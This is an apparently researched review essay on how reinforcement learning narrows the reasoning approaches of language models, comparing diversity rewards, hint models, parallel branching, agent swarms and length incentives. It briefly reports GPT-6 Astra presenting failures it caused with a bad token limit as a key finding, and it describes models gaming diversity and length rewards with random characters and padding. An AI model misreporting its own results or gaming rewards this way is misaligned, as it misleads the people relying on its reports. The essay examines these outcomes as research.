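Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, criticise diversity methods in general for relying on stand-ins such as overlapping word sequences, similarity between text embeddings, or counts of distinct answers. They argue that these measures pick up surface variation and miss meaningful differences in reasoning. The counting problem supports their argument. Each row below compares a rollout with one that uses subtraction and gets 800.

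| Second rollout | Different answer? | Different text? | Different strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction in other words, 800 | No | Yes | No |
| Nearly the same text with a slip, 790 | Yes | Barely | No |
| Blocks, 800 | No | Yes | Yes |

You can't identify the third rollout as a different approach by comparing answers or text. A competent judge could identify it, but its classification would still depend on how finely its instructions distinguish between strategies.

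Their own method, RLRT, does not compare rollouts. It runs the model a second time over each correct rollout, with a known solution in the context. The model with the solution is called the teacher. RLRT makes a larger update for each chosen token that the original model gave a higher probability than the teacher does. For example, if the model gave a token 30% and the teacher gives it 20%, the ratio is 1.5, which counts as a sign of independent reasoning. A limit on the ratio keeps the update weights from becoming extreme.

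On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 27.9% accuracy with RLRT and 19.8% with GRPO. Its pass@16 was 63.3% with RLRT and 40.0% with GRPO, a difference of seven problems on a 30-problem exam. On MATH500, where GRPO already did well, RLRT improved both measures by less than a point.

It is less clear that RLRT identifies new approaches. An attempt can differ from one known solution and still use the model's usual method, and the difference may again be one of wording. The tokens RLRT favours include "wait", "another" and "consider". "Another" could introduce a second method, but "wait" often introduces a check, which is depth. Kim, Jeon and colleagues also treat an ideal teacher as the same model given that the attempt will succeed. Under that assumption, the tokens RLRT strengthens are exactly those that make success less likely than the average choice at that point. Strengthening them might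 preserve unusual routes that work or reward detours from which the model happened to recover, and the benchmark scores cannot distinguish between these effects.

Studies can measure the variety of approaches better by using tasks such as HypoSpace and Countdown, which have complete lists of solutions, or database queries, where the structure of the query can be treated as the strategy. For ordinary mathematics, a study could train with one judge, count strategies with another, and have people check a sample of both judges' decisions.

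### How the methods compare

The studies used different models and tests, so their gains are not directly comparable. All changes in the table are relative to GRPO or a close variant.

| Method | One attempt | Many attempts | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for repeated answers | +0.1 to +3.1 points | pass@32: +1.4 to +4.8 points | Counting answers |
| Inverse probability scaling | Not stated | 2.7 to 6.4 times as many valid answers | Counting outcomes |
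| Pass@k training | Same or slightly higher | Pass@k keeps rising | Almost none, but needs at least *k* rollouts |
| Poly-EPO | Not its main gain | Pass@k up to 20% higher | One judge call per problem |
| RLRT, two base models | +0.8 to +8.1 points | pass@16: 0 to +23.3 points | A second pass over correct rollouts |

Running the judge takes the most compute. At 128 problems per step, Poly-EPO's 850 steps required almost 109,000 judge calls, each covering up to about 33,000 tokens of rollouts.

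Zhou proposes a stricter standard than beating GRPO. Under it, a method has not solved shrinking coverage if it raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 below the starting model's. Song and colleagues tested their trained models only up to 32 attempts, and Kim, Jeon and colleagues reported results for 16, so neither method has yet been shown to meet that standard.

All these gains appear at test time, when the model receives no bonus, but that doesn't establish whether they would survive further training without one. When Chen, Qin and colleagues switched back to the ordinary reward after pass@k training, single-attempt performance rose above that of a model trained with the ordinary reward throughout. The accuracy gains can therefore last, but they did not count how many methods the model used. The equations for competing approaches predict that the more common one would start to gain share again,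 though slowly if the two were nearly balanced. In Moussa and colleagues' database experiment, ordinary GRPO erased the benefit of fine-tuning on varied solutions, so gains from a bonus might be lost in the same way.

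## Can a model be trained to plan several approaches before or during its reasoning?

Developers can also build alternatives into the way a model works, instead of rewarding separate rollouts for being different. A model can write down several ideas before it starts solving, open parallel branches partway through a trace, or hand parts of a task to other agents. These methods all allow the model to explore more broadly, but a model rewarded only for right answers often stops using them, or uses them to produce near-copies of one approach.

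### Writing hints before solving

RLAD, which Qu and colleagues proposed alongside their claim about depth, uses two models. One reads the problem and writes short hints, called abstractions. The other solves the problem with a hint in its prompt. On the counting problem, one hint might suggest subtracting the multiples and correcting for the overlap, while another might suggest looking for a pattern that repeats every 15 numbers. Different hints can start the solver on different approaches, which matters if models lose many of their alternatives near the start of a trace.

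Each model has its own reward. A hint $z$ for problem $x$ earns the solver's average success rate when it uses that hint:

$$R_{\text{hint}}(x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sol}}(\cdot\mid x,z)}\left[\text{correct}(y)\right]$$

If the solver gets 6 of 10 attempts right with a hint, the hint's reward is 0.6. The hint model could solve the problem itself and put the answer in the hint, so its instructions forbid this and another model checks hints for leaked answers.

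The solver receives the ordinary RLVR reward only when it has a hint. Its training also includes problems without hints, where its reward is always 0. If it were rewarded on those problems too, the solver could learn to solve everything in its usual way and ignore the hints. The hint model would then have no influence over its own reward and nothing to learn from. With the reward fixed at 0, only the KL penalty acts on problems without hints, and it keeps the solver close to its starting behaviour there.

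The solver can then raise its reward by learning to use the hints or by getting better at arithmetic, which improves accuracy on problems with hints even if the solver ignores them. Qu and colleagues argue that only the first is possible, which is too strong. In their results, the solver's accuracy without hints rose by more than four points on AIME 2025, although it never earned a reward for solving problems without hints.

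### How much the hints helped

The solver was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger model, wrote the first hints by summarising several attempts at each problem. Qu and colleagues kept the hints that raised another model's success rate and fine-tuned the hint model on them. They then trained it further on batches of hints they had already scored, because running the solver on every new hint during training would have taken too much compute.

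The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025. DAPO is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems without hints.

| Solver | No hint | Average over four hints | Best of four hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.75% | 36.25% | 40.00% |
| DAPO | 37.92% | 34.90% | 39.79% |
| RLAD | 38.04% | 42.45% | 48.33% |

The most useful comparison is between RLAD with hints, at 42.45%, and DAPO without them, at 37.92%, a gain of 4.5 points or 12% in relative terms. The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on this exam, but the table does not support that figure. Even the best of the four hints gives only a 27% improvement, and nobody can pick the best hint without knowing the answers. The closest match to the reported 44% is a 43% improvement, which compares the best hint after RLAD with the untrained solver, not with DAPO.

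Without a hint, RLAD and DAPO performed almost equally, so RLAD's advantage came from having hints at test time. DAPO's solver did worse with hints than without, which suggests that a solver needs training to benefit from them. The gains were smaller on the other two test sets, where RLAD with hints beat DAPO without them by 3.2 points on a set of hard problems and by 1.9 points on AMC 2023.

Much of the gain on AIME 2025 also depended on the order of the training problems. RLAD trained the solver on easy problems first, then medium ones. Without this curriculum, its accuracy with hints was 37.50%, no better than DAPO's. Rewarding the solver for answers written without hints, as well as with them, lowered accuracy by only one more point, about a third of a problem. Qu and colleagues say that DAPO used the same prompts, but the comparison isolates the effect of hints only if DAPO also had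 the same curriculum.

They also compared $n$ hints with $n$ solutions each against $n^2$ solutions without hints. The pass rate was 0.71 with hints and 0.65 without at $n=16$, and 0.87 with hints and 0.82 without at $n=256$. These values of $n$ are probably the total numbers of attempts, because all the values tested (1, 4, 16, 64 and 256) are perfect squares, and Setlur and colleagues found that the same starting model already solved 65.2% of this exam within 32 attempts. Taken literally, $n=256$ would mean 65,536 attempts per problem. On either reading, the difference is about two problems. The gap persists with more attempts, which is encouraging, because if hints only made familiar solutions more reliable, repeated sampling without hints would have closed it.

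### Do the hints add breadth?

Other measurements support the idea that hints change the approach. Qu and colleagues turned solutions into vectors and found that two solutions written with different hints were less alike than two written with the same hint or with no hint. In o4-mini's judgments of 200 pairs of hints and solutions, solutions usually followed their own hint more closely than an unrelated one.

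But some of the paper's hints are warnings rather than approaches, such as a reminder to discard any root that makes a denominator zero. After training, a larger share of the hints were step-by-step procedures. These may start the solver on a new method, or may only help it carry out the one it would have chosen anyway.

Nothing in the reward makes the hints differ from one another, either. A hint's reward is the success rate it produces, so if two hints are equally useful, the more common one should become even more common, for the same reason that the more common of two correct approaches does. The initial variety comes from the fine-tuning data, and longer training could reduce it. Qu and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a single model to write both hints and solutions: it quickly lost the ability to propose hints during reinforcement learning. Using separate models for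 hints and solutions may therefore protect the planning step from the pressure to go straight to an answer.

Hints from the trained model also raised o4-mini's single-attempt accuracy from 80.4% to 85.8% and its pass@4 from 84.8% to 90.0%. Qu and colleagues present this as a weaker model helping a stronger one, but the weaker model had learned from o4-mini's own hints. The gain may therefore come more from the separate planning step than from any idea that o4-mini lacked.

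### Opening branches inside a trace

*Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the alternatives inside a single trace. At any point, the model can write a marker that opens a parallel block, write two or more paths, summarise them and carry on. Part of the appeal is that a path need not inherit another path's mistakes, which is the danger ParaThinker's experiment with wrong openings was meant to expose. In one version of the method, a path can still draw on the paths written before it, while in the other a mask hides the paths from each other until the summary.

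Qwen3-4B-Base, the starting model, never opens parallel blocks, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce at first. Prompting a stronger model for examples worked on 83.7% of the easy problems in GSM8K but on none of the harder training problems. Zheng and colleagues therefore used the easy examples to teach only the format. For the unmasked version, they then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K, where a rollout earned +1 if it had a right answer and a parallel block, and −1 otherwise. Finally, they trained on the harder problems, rewarding only accuracy.

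The finished model averaged 48.9% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.1% for ordinary GRPO. But it had mostly stopped branching. The share of its responses containing a parallel block fell from 95.6% after fine-tuning to 27.3% after reinforcement learning. For the masked version, the share fell further, to 13.6%, when accuracy was the only reward. The next table shows that version's results under other rewards.

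| Reward | Responses with a parallel block | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 13.6% | 17.7% | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Parallel blocks | 80.3% | 17.7% | 59.4% | 81.7% |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 67.5% | 84.5% |

The alternating scheme rewards only accuracy in eight of every ten training steps. In the other two, a correct answer gets a reward of 1.2 with a parallel block and 1.0 without one. This small bonus kept branching common without a clear loss of accuracy.

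### From exploring to checking

Zheng and colleagues also tracked where the blocks appeared. As reinforcement learning progressed, the model went from opening them near the beginning of a trace to opening them closer to the end. They conclude that the model first used branches to search for a solution and later to check one it had already found. They argue that this change occurs because early branching becomes risky once the model can usually solve a problem along its preferred path, whereas checking at the end rarely spoils a right answer.

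A simple calculation points the same way. Suppose a block has two paths that each succeed with probability $p$, and the summary always recognises a right answer. Two copies of the same path succeed with probability $p$, and two independent paths succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. The benefit of independence is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^2-p = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9. So a reward for right answers favours real alternatives, but less so as the model improves. If the summary picks a path at random, the benefit is zero whatever the value of $p$.

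The evidence for the change of purpose is the positions of the blocks and two example traces. The positions show when the model branches, but not whether it uses a late block to try a second method or to repeat the first calculation.

Branching may be useful even if the model later abandons it. In another run, Zheng and colleagues used the alternating reward for 200 steps and then rewarded accuracy alone. Parallel blocks became rarer, yet accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%, which they report as a 42.9% relative improvement over the baseline. They argue that the forced exploration led the model to better strategies that it could later use without branching. However, a peak on a 30-problem exam is weak evidence. The experiment also had no control in which the first 200 steps encouraged some other change of format, so the benefit might not come from trying different approaches.

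### Two paths with the same idea

In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) reproduced Parallel-R1 and took 1,156 blocks with two paths each from the model at step 200. They had GPT-5-mini score how similar the paths in each pair were in approach, structure, technique and style. In 61.81% of the pairs, the score was at least 0.9, where 1 means the same.

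In one example, the Parallel-R1 model is asked how many complex numbers satisfy $z^5=\bar z$. The correct answer is 7, but the model makes an algebra mistake and gets 8 before it opens a parallel block. The block's two paths look like independent checks, but both reuse the faulty equation, so neither could have found the mistake. Both report 8, and the model treats this agreement as confirmation in its summary.

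The 61.81% figure depends on one judge and one checkpoint. Qian and colleagues did not score the model before reinforcement learning, so the figure does not show that reinforcement learning made the paths alike. The fine-tuning examples came from easy school problems, which often have only one natural solution, so the model may have learned to write near-duplicates during fine-tuning. The result does show that a model can use the parallel format regularly and still gain little breadth from it.

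Their remedy, Diverse Parallel Thinking (DPT), adds a small reward when paths begin differently. In the main version, a block with two paths earns the bonus if their first tokens differ. The bonus has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for a right answer, and applies in only two of every ten training steps.

This is a very rough test of whether two approaches differ. On the counting problem, paths that begin "Subtract the multiples" and "We subtract the multiples" would earn the bonus despite using the same method, while paths that begin "First, subtract the multiples" and "First, split the numbers into blocks" would not, despite using different methods. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that different openings can lead to the same strategy, but they expect an early difference to make later differences more likely. This agrees with Kim and No's finding that varying the first token made whole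 responses more varied.

The paths did become less alike. Their average word overlap fell sharply, and GPT-5-mini rated them as more varied on all five of its criteria. The paper's main example is less convincing. On the same complex-number problem, the DPT model opens its block to solve $r^5=r$. One path factors the equation, and the other, though labelled geometric, relies on the same fact, $r^4=1$. The model gets the right answer because it handles the angles correctly outside the block.

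DPT improved accuracy modestly, averaging 51.3% over seven scores on mathematics problems, compared with 49.3% for Parallel-R1 and 48.6% for GRPO. The largest gain was in pass@16 on AIME 2024, but the paper reports that score as 43.3% in one table and 40.2% in another, for what seems to be the same model. Qian and colleagues also chose the one-token rule because it had the best average of seven variants on these same test problems, although all seven beat the version with no diversity reward.

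Results on AIME 2025 with more attempts are more informative about coverage.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 33.3% | 48.3% | 56.0% |
| Parallel-R1 | 18.3% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| DPT | 18.5% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 57.0% |

With 64 or more attempts, plain GRPO, whose traces had no branches, solved more problems than Parallel-R1. Parallel branches within a trace therefore did not preserve variety across rollouts. DPT closed the gap, but at 256 attempts it scored only one point higher than GRPO, or about a third of a problem.

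### When an orchestrator falls back to serial work

Similar problems arise in much larger systems that split work between agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, describes a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In its "agent swarm" mode, an orchestrator can create subagents, give them tasks and combine their results. During training, the subagents stay frozen and only the orchestrator learns. This avoids having to work out which subagents deserve credit for a correct final answer, since a correct answer does not mean that every subagent did well.

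The team found that an orchestrator can end up doing all the work itself, a failure they call serial collapse. In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes it as common and attributes it to delayed and unreliable feedback from subagents. The sampling problem that affects rare approaches probably also contributes. If early attempts at delegation usually fail, the orchestrator delegates less often and has fewer chances to learn when delegation helps.

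To counter this, the reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. That alone would encourage it to create many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, which the team calls spurious parallelism, so the second part rewards subtasks the subagents complete. The third part measures success on the whole task. The weights on the first two parts, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training, which leaves task success as the only reward.

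A limit on time continues to favour parallel work after the bonuses have gone. The team measures the length of an attempt in critical steps:

$$C=\sum_t \big(m_t+\max_i s_{t,i}\big)$$

At each stage $t$, this adds the orchestrator's steps, $m_t$, to the largest $s_{t,i}$, where $s_{t,i}$ is the number of steps that subagent $i$ takes. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step dividing 62 steps of work among three subagents. The stage counts as 41 critical steps if they take 10, 12 and 40 steps, but only 22 if they take 20, 21 and 21. Extra subagents help only if they shorten the longest branch. The team also built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, but did not tell the model to work in parallel.

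Parallelism rose gradually during K2.5's training, whereas in Parallel-R1 branching declined once accuracy became the only reward. The lasting pressure from tasks and time limits may explain the difference better than the temporary bonuses, but this is a guess because the K2.5 report does not include runs that remove each of these in turn. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, but finds that Moonshot has not disclosed enough for others to reproduce it.

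The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. Much of that gap comes from managing long contexts. A single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many pieces of information, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The comparisons do not control for total computation, and each subagent could take up to 100 steps.

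Running more subagents in parallel does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents ran at once and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Working in parallel also doesn't require trying different approaches. An orchestrator asked for the founding dates of 60 companies might give ten subagents six companies each, and all ten could search in the same way. The reward has no term for using different methods. K2.5 is therefore good evidence that large models can be trained not to default to working serially, but only indirect evidence about breadth of reasoning.

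### Making the trace longer instead

In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang and colleagues make the opposite proposal. They keep a single line of text and reward the model for extending it. They reason that a short trace has no room for many ideas, and that models rarely produce long ones. If the probability of stopping is at least $\epsilon$ at every token, the probability that a trace has length $L$ is below

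$$(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$$

They call this the "shallow exploration trap". The bound is correct, but it is weak unless $\epsilon$ is fairly large. A model in the middle of a calculation gives the end token almost no probability. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the bound for a trace of 8,000 tokens is 0.992, which rules out almost nothing. The better argument for the method is the empirical finding that traces in their ordinary GRPO run stopped growing at about the point where accuracy levelled off.

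The method, length-incentivised exploration (LIE), does not change the reward for right answers. It reduces the reward for a wrong answer if the trace is shorter than a target, which is the starting model's length on that problem plus a fixed increment. A wrong trace that falls 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1. LIE also penalises traces that repeat the same ten-token sequences more than ten times.

LIE deliberately strengthens the effect that Setlur and colleagues found, in which failed rollouts make the model less likely to stop. It also lets the model learn from groups in which every rollout is wrong, because longer failures can score higher than shorter ones. The model therefore learns to keep working on problems it cannot yet solve.

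Adding LIE to the training algorithm raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 49.4% to 53.8%, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.5% to 26.7%. The average gain was smaller for larger models, at 7.6 points with 1.7 billion parameters, 4.4 with 4 billion and 2.5 with 8 billion, so the method may help stronger models less. A second stage of training with a limit of 12,000 tokens instead of 8,192 added another 2.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model.

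The choice of what to reward made a large difference:

- With only the length reward, accuracy improved but the model padded its traces with repetition.
- With only the penalty for repetition, traces stayed short.
- With a direct reward for the number of distinct token sequences, the model learned to write random characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, and accuracy dropped.
- With a target 8,000 tokens above the starting length, the model fell into loops of repeated text.

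*Kimi K2.5* reports success with nearly the opposite approach. The team trained an earlier model, K2 Thinking, in alternating phases with and without a tight token budget. Its outputs became 25% to 30% shorter with almost no loss of performance, partly because it repeated fewer checks. The two results are compatible because K2 Thinking already used about 30,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, while the models in the LIE experiments started with much shorter traces and had more to gain from extra length.

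### Does extra length bring extra alternatives?

Wang and colleagues report that LIE made the model consider more alternatives within a trace. They used Claude 3.7 to count types of reasoning and found that instances of backtracking rose from 103 to 121. They also had Claude turn 40 traces on AIME problems into graphs, where depth is the longest chain of steps and width is the average number of branches. In one example, the ordinary model follows a single line of reasoning to a wrong answer, while the LIE model switches to polar form, checks its work, finds a calculation error and gets the right answer.

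Average width rose from 2.15 to 2.30 and average depth from 13.8 to 14.75. Both rose by about 7%, so the traces did not become broader relative to their depth. The increase in width is small for a sample of 40, and the paper gives no margin of error. Wang and colleagues count verification paths as well as new hypotheses towards width, so some of the added branches may be further checks on the same approach. To distinguish these checks from new approaches, they would need to sort the branches by method and compare traces of equal length.

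## When is depth the better use of effort?

Training away an approach does harm only if that approach would have been useful. Training is partly meant to drop methods that fail, and a user who wants one answer loses nothing if the model always picks its most reliable method. On the counting problem, a model that always subtracts the multiples and always gets 800 serves that user better than one that sometimes tries to list remainders and loses track.

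### What an extra approach is worth

Of the two invented models used to explain pass@k, A is right on 30% of its attempts at every problem, while B is right on 90% of its attempts at half the problems and never solves the rest. With sixteen attempts at a problem, A almost always produces a right answer, but the user has to find it among about eleven wrong ones. On the problems B can solve, a large majority of its answers are right, so a simple vote finds the right one. A is therefore more useful than B only if the user can pick out a right answer from A's attempts on more than half the problems.

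A proof checker or a thorough set of tests can do this reliably, but a vote may not. If most of A's wrong attempts make the same mistake, the wrong answer gets the most votes, and extra attempts only make that more certain.

Breadth is also the better use of effort when the favoured approach cannot work or when the goal is a new idea. In Si and colleagues' experiment on research ideas, the model's average reward rose as its suggestions became less varied, but its best ideas did not clearly improve.

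### When to change approach after a failure

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, work out when a model should abandon an approach that has just failed. Suppose it starts with approach $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that attempts using this approach succeed with probability $\theta_i$. After a failure, it can retry the same approach or switch to one of the others at random. Always switching, instead of always retrying, changes the chance of success within two attempts by

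$$\sum_i \pi_i(1-\theta_i)(\bar\theta_{-i}-\theta_i)$$

where $\bar\theta_{-i}$ is the average success rate of the other approaches. The factor $\pi_i(1-\theta_i)$ is the probability that the model chose approach $i$ and failed. Switching therefore helps if failures come mostly from approaches that are worse than the alternatives.

In the following example there are four approaches. The best one succeeds 60% of the time and the other three 20%.

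| How often the model starts with the best approach | Success if it retries | Success if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 52% |
| 40% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% |

A model that chooses its approach at random should switch to another if the first fails. Once training has led it to choose the best approach more than 40% of the time, retrying the same approach works better. Narrowing can therefore make depth the right policy, if training has settled on the best approach. A model that always starts with one of the weaker approaches has a 36% chance of success if it retries and a 47% chance if it switches.

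The formula assumes that a retry succeeds as often as the first attempt, which overstates the benefit of retrying when an approach cannot work on the problem. Random switching is also a weak baseline, because a model that recognises a promising alternative would gain more from switching. Choraria and colleagues did not test the formula on real traces, because a "wait" may introduce a new approach or continue the old one.

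### Refining six openings or starting sixteen times

They did test a related choice on eight models from three families, using 1,024 of the hardest problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. The baseline was sixteen independent attempts per problem. For the alternative, each model wrote 32 short openings, and a formula based on token probabilities selected six that differed from one another. The model completed those six and used the remaining ten attempts to improve the ones that failed. In the branching version, it returned to a high-entropy token in the failed attempt and continued differently. In the critique version, it criticised its failed attempt and tried again.

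The discarded openings used at most 6,656 tokens, fewer than one full attempt uses, so the budgets were close to equal. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once.

| Model | Sixteen fresh attempts | Branching | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
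| Olmo 3 7B, instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron 3 30B, post-trained | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Refinement helped every model that had been trained beyond pretraining, although Qwen's instruct version gained only five or six problems. It made two of the three base models much worse. The Olmo base model gained almost as many points from branching as Qwen's RLVR version did, although the paper describes base models as staying near the baseline or getting worse.

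For the Qwen base model, the ten refinements seem to have helped very little. A model that solves 90% of problems within sixteen independent attempts must solve at least 58% within six. It would solve exactly 58% if all the problems were equally hard for it, and more otherwise. Refinement reached 64%, so the ten refinements added at most about six points, assuming that the selected openings were as good as random ones. The selected openings may have been worse, but the effects of selection and refinement can't be separated because the experiment had no run that selected varied openings and skipped the refinement.

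Some of the gains in trained models may come from finishing more answers. Nemotron's post-trained version often ran out of tokens, and Choraria and colleagues attribute both its low baseline and its large improvement to this. The other RLVR models also wrote long traces, even though their limit was 11,264 tokens instead of the usual 7,168. It is also unclear whether the settings were the same for all models. The main text describes them as fixed, but an appendix describes choosing the best variant for each model, which would favour refinement.

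Both refinement methods rely on identifying failed attempts, so they suit tasks with a reliable check, but on those tasks breadth from a base model was hard to beat. Even after refinement, the Qwen and Olmo RLVR models solved fewer problems than their base models with sixteen fresh attempts, though token limits and lucky guesses could explain part of the gap.

### Diversity, or skill at refinement?

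Choraria and colleagues attribute the pattern to how varied a model's attempts are. They argue that a trained model's attempts already resemble one another, so it gains more from carrying out its approach better than from sampling again. A base model still has approaches to discover, and refining a few openings leaves fewer attempts for finding them.

Their theory gives a condition for this. Suppose a model has $N$ attempts, spends a fraction $\alpha$ of them on exploring, and devotes the rest to the best approach it finds. Let $\theta_*$ be the success rate of that approach and $\bar\theta$ the model's overall success rate. If the exploratory attempts earn no credit themselves, concentrating on one approach does at least as well as fresh sampling when

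$$(1-\theta_*)^{(1-\alpha)N} \le (1-\bar\theta)^N$$

If six of sixteen attempts are exploratory and the overall success rate is 10%, depth is the better use of effort only if the best approach succeeds at least 15.5% of the time. The model must also sample that approach at least 32% of the time to have a 90% chance of finding it within the six exploratory attempts. So depth is preferable when one approach is clearly better than average and common enough to appear early. The calculation also assumes that the model can identify the best approach.

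The condition weakens the explanation when a model has very little diversity. If the model uses the same approach every time, $\theta_*$ equals $\bar\theta$ and concentrating on that approach gains nothing. Refinement can then help only by raising $\theta_*$, which requires the model to be good at refinement. The theory can therefore explain the gains only if trained models are better at repairing their own work, which is the obvious alternative explanation.

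That alternative is plausible, because a base model has had little practice criticising answers on request. But poor self-criticism can't fully explain the result, since branching produced a similar pattern without any critique.

Measured diversity does not predict well, across model families, how much refinement helps. Choraria and colleagues turned responses into vectors and calculated how far they typically lay from their average. This spread was 0.40 for the Olmo base model and 0.35 for the Qwen base model. The more varied Olmo gained from refinement, while Qwen lost 26 points. Within each family, the base model was more varied than the instruct version. Much of that variety came from wrong answers, but even the base models' correct responses (0.30 to 0.41) were more spread out than the instruct models' responses overall (0.24 to 0.32).

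Giving each model the other's failed attempts would help to separate the two explanations. If a trained model repaired a base model's failed attempts much more often than the base model did, skill would account for much of the difference.

Refinement by branching did not help during training. Choraria and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary rollouts and with branching, and compared the best accuracy each reached on 128 held-out problems. The base model went from 10% to 27% with ordinary rollouts but only to 16% with branching. The post-trained version went from 37% to 61% with ordinary rollouts and 59% with branching, a difference of two or three problems. The researchers had not tuned the branching settings for training.

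### How the task changes the balance

In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared breadth and depth in models that judge which of two responses is better. Breadth means judging by many criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. Depth means solving the task first and then judging the responses against that solution. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on different kinds of judgment, then trained it with RLVR, rewarding correct verdicts. The table shows how often the verdicts were right on questions of preference and of correctness.

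| Kind of judgment | Preference, after SFT | Correctness, after SFT | Preference, after RLVR | Correctness, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After SFT, breadth helped with preference and hurt correctness, while depth did the reverse. After RLVR, depth matched breadth on preference and stayed 6.2 points ahead on correctness. The mixed version, whose fine-tuning data used breadth for preference questions and depth for correctness questions, did best. This is good evidence that the task matters, but breadth here means covering more criteria, which is different from trying more ways to solve a problem.

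For ordinary problem solving, neither pure depth nor pure breadth seems best. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and length of traces for small Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, taking a majority vote over the answers. At a fixed token budget, accuracy depended heavily on the split between number and length. RLAD, comparing at equal numbers of attempts, also found it better to divide the attempts among different hints.

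The answer that eventually won the vote often took the lead early, on average when the traces had reached 31% of the length of the longest one. Stopping once the majority was stable, and dropping traces whose answers kept differing from it, cut the tokens used by a 0.6-billion-parameter model by 22% without reducing accuracy. Dropping those traces does little harm when a vote chooses the answer, because a rare correct answer would have lost anyway. If a checker chooses the answer instead, the same rule could discard the only correct trace.

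### What the strongest systems show

Most of these experiments used small open models. Public evidence about the strongest systems covers what they achieve, not how many approaches they consider, and it differs greatly between open-ended research and mathematics.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, as one would expect of models that explore too little.

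Too little checking can also spoil research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in an earlier round of tests, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The remedy was to check the set-up rather than try a different approach.

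The results in mathematics are much more favourable. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. They included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so these systems were not succeeding mainly by searching for exceptions.

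Some of the proofs avoid the approach on which mathematicians had been stuck. Mathematicians had long known that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. They could not extend this result to fractions because nobody could find a suitable definition of the whole numbers within the fractions. OpenAI's model proved the result for fractions without such a definition (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

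Other proofs use known ideas in unexpected ways. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and calls those solutions deeply creative. Reusing an existing idea, as Epoch's models did, is therefore not always a sign of narrowness. It depends on whether the model can identify other problems where the idea applies.

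Mathematics also meets the conditions that favour breadth, because proofs can be checked and failed attempts waste only computation. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, 63% of which it counts as full solutions. According to Leech and colleagues, each took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. That figure does not show whether the model developed one approach at length or tried dozens, and OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten results. It has not published the failed attempts, where repetition of one approach would be easiest to see.

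Neither body of evidence isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Doing so would require counting how many approaches the same model uses before and after this training, and the leading laboratories have not published such counts. A model could lose many of its methods for routine problems and still solve famous ones, either because its remaining methods are very strong or because the system around it supplies the variety.
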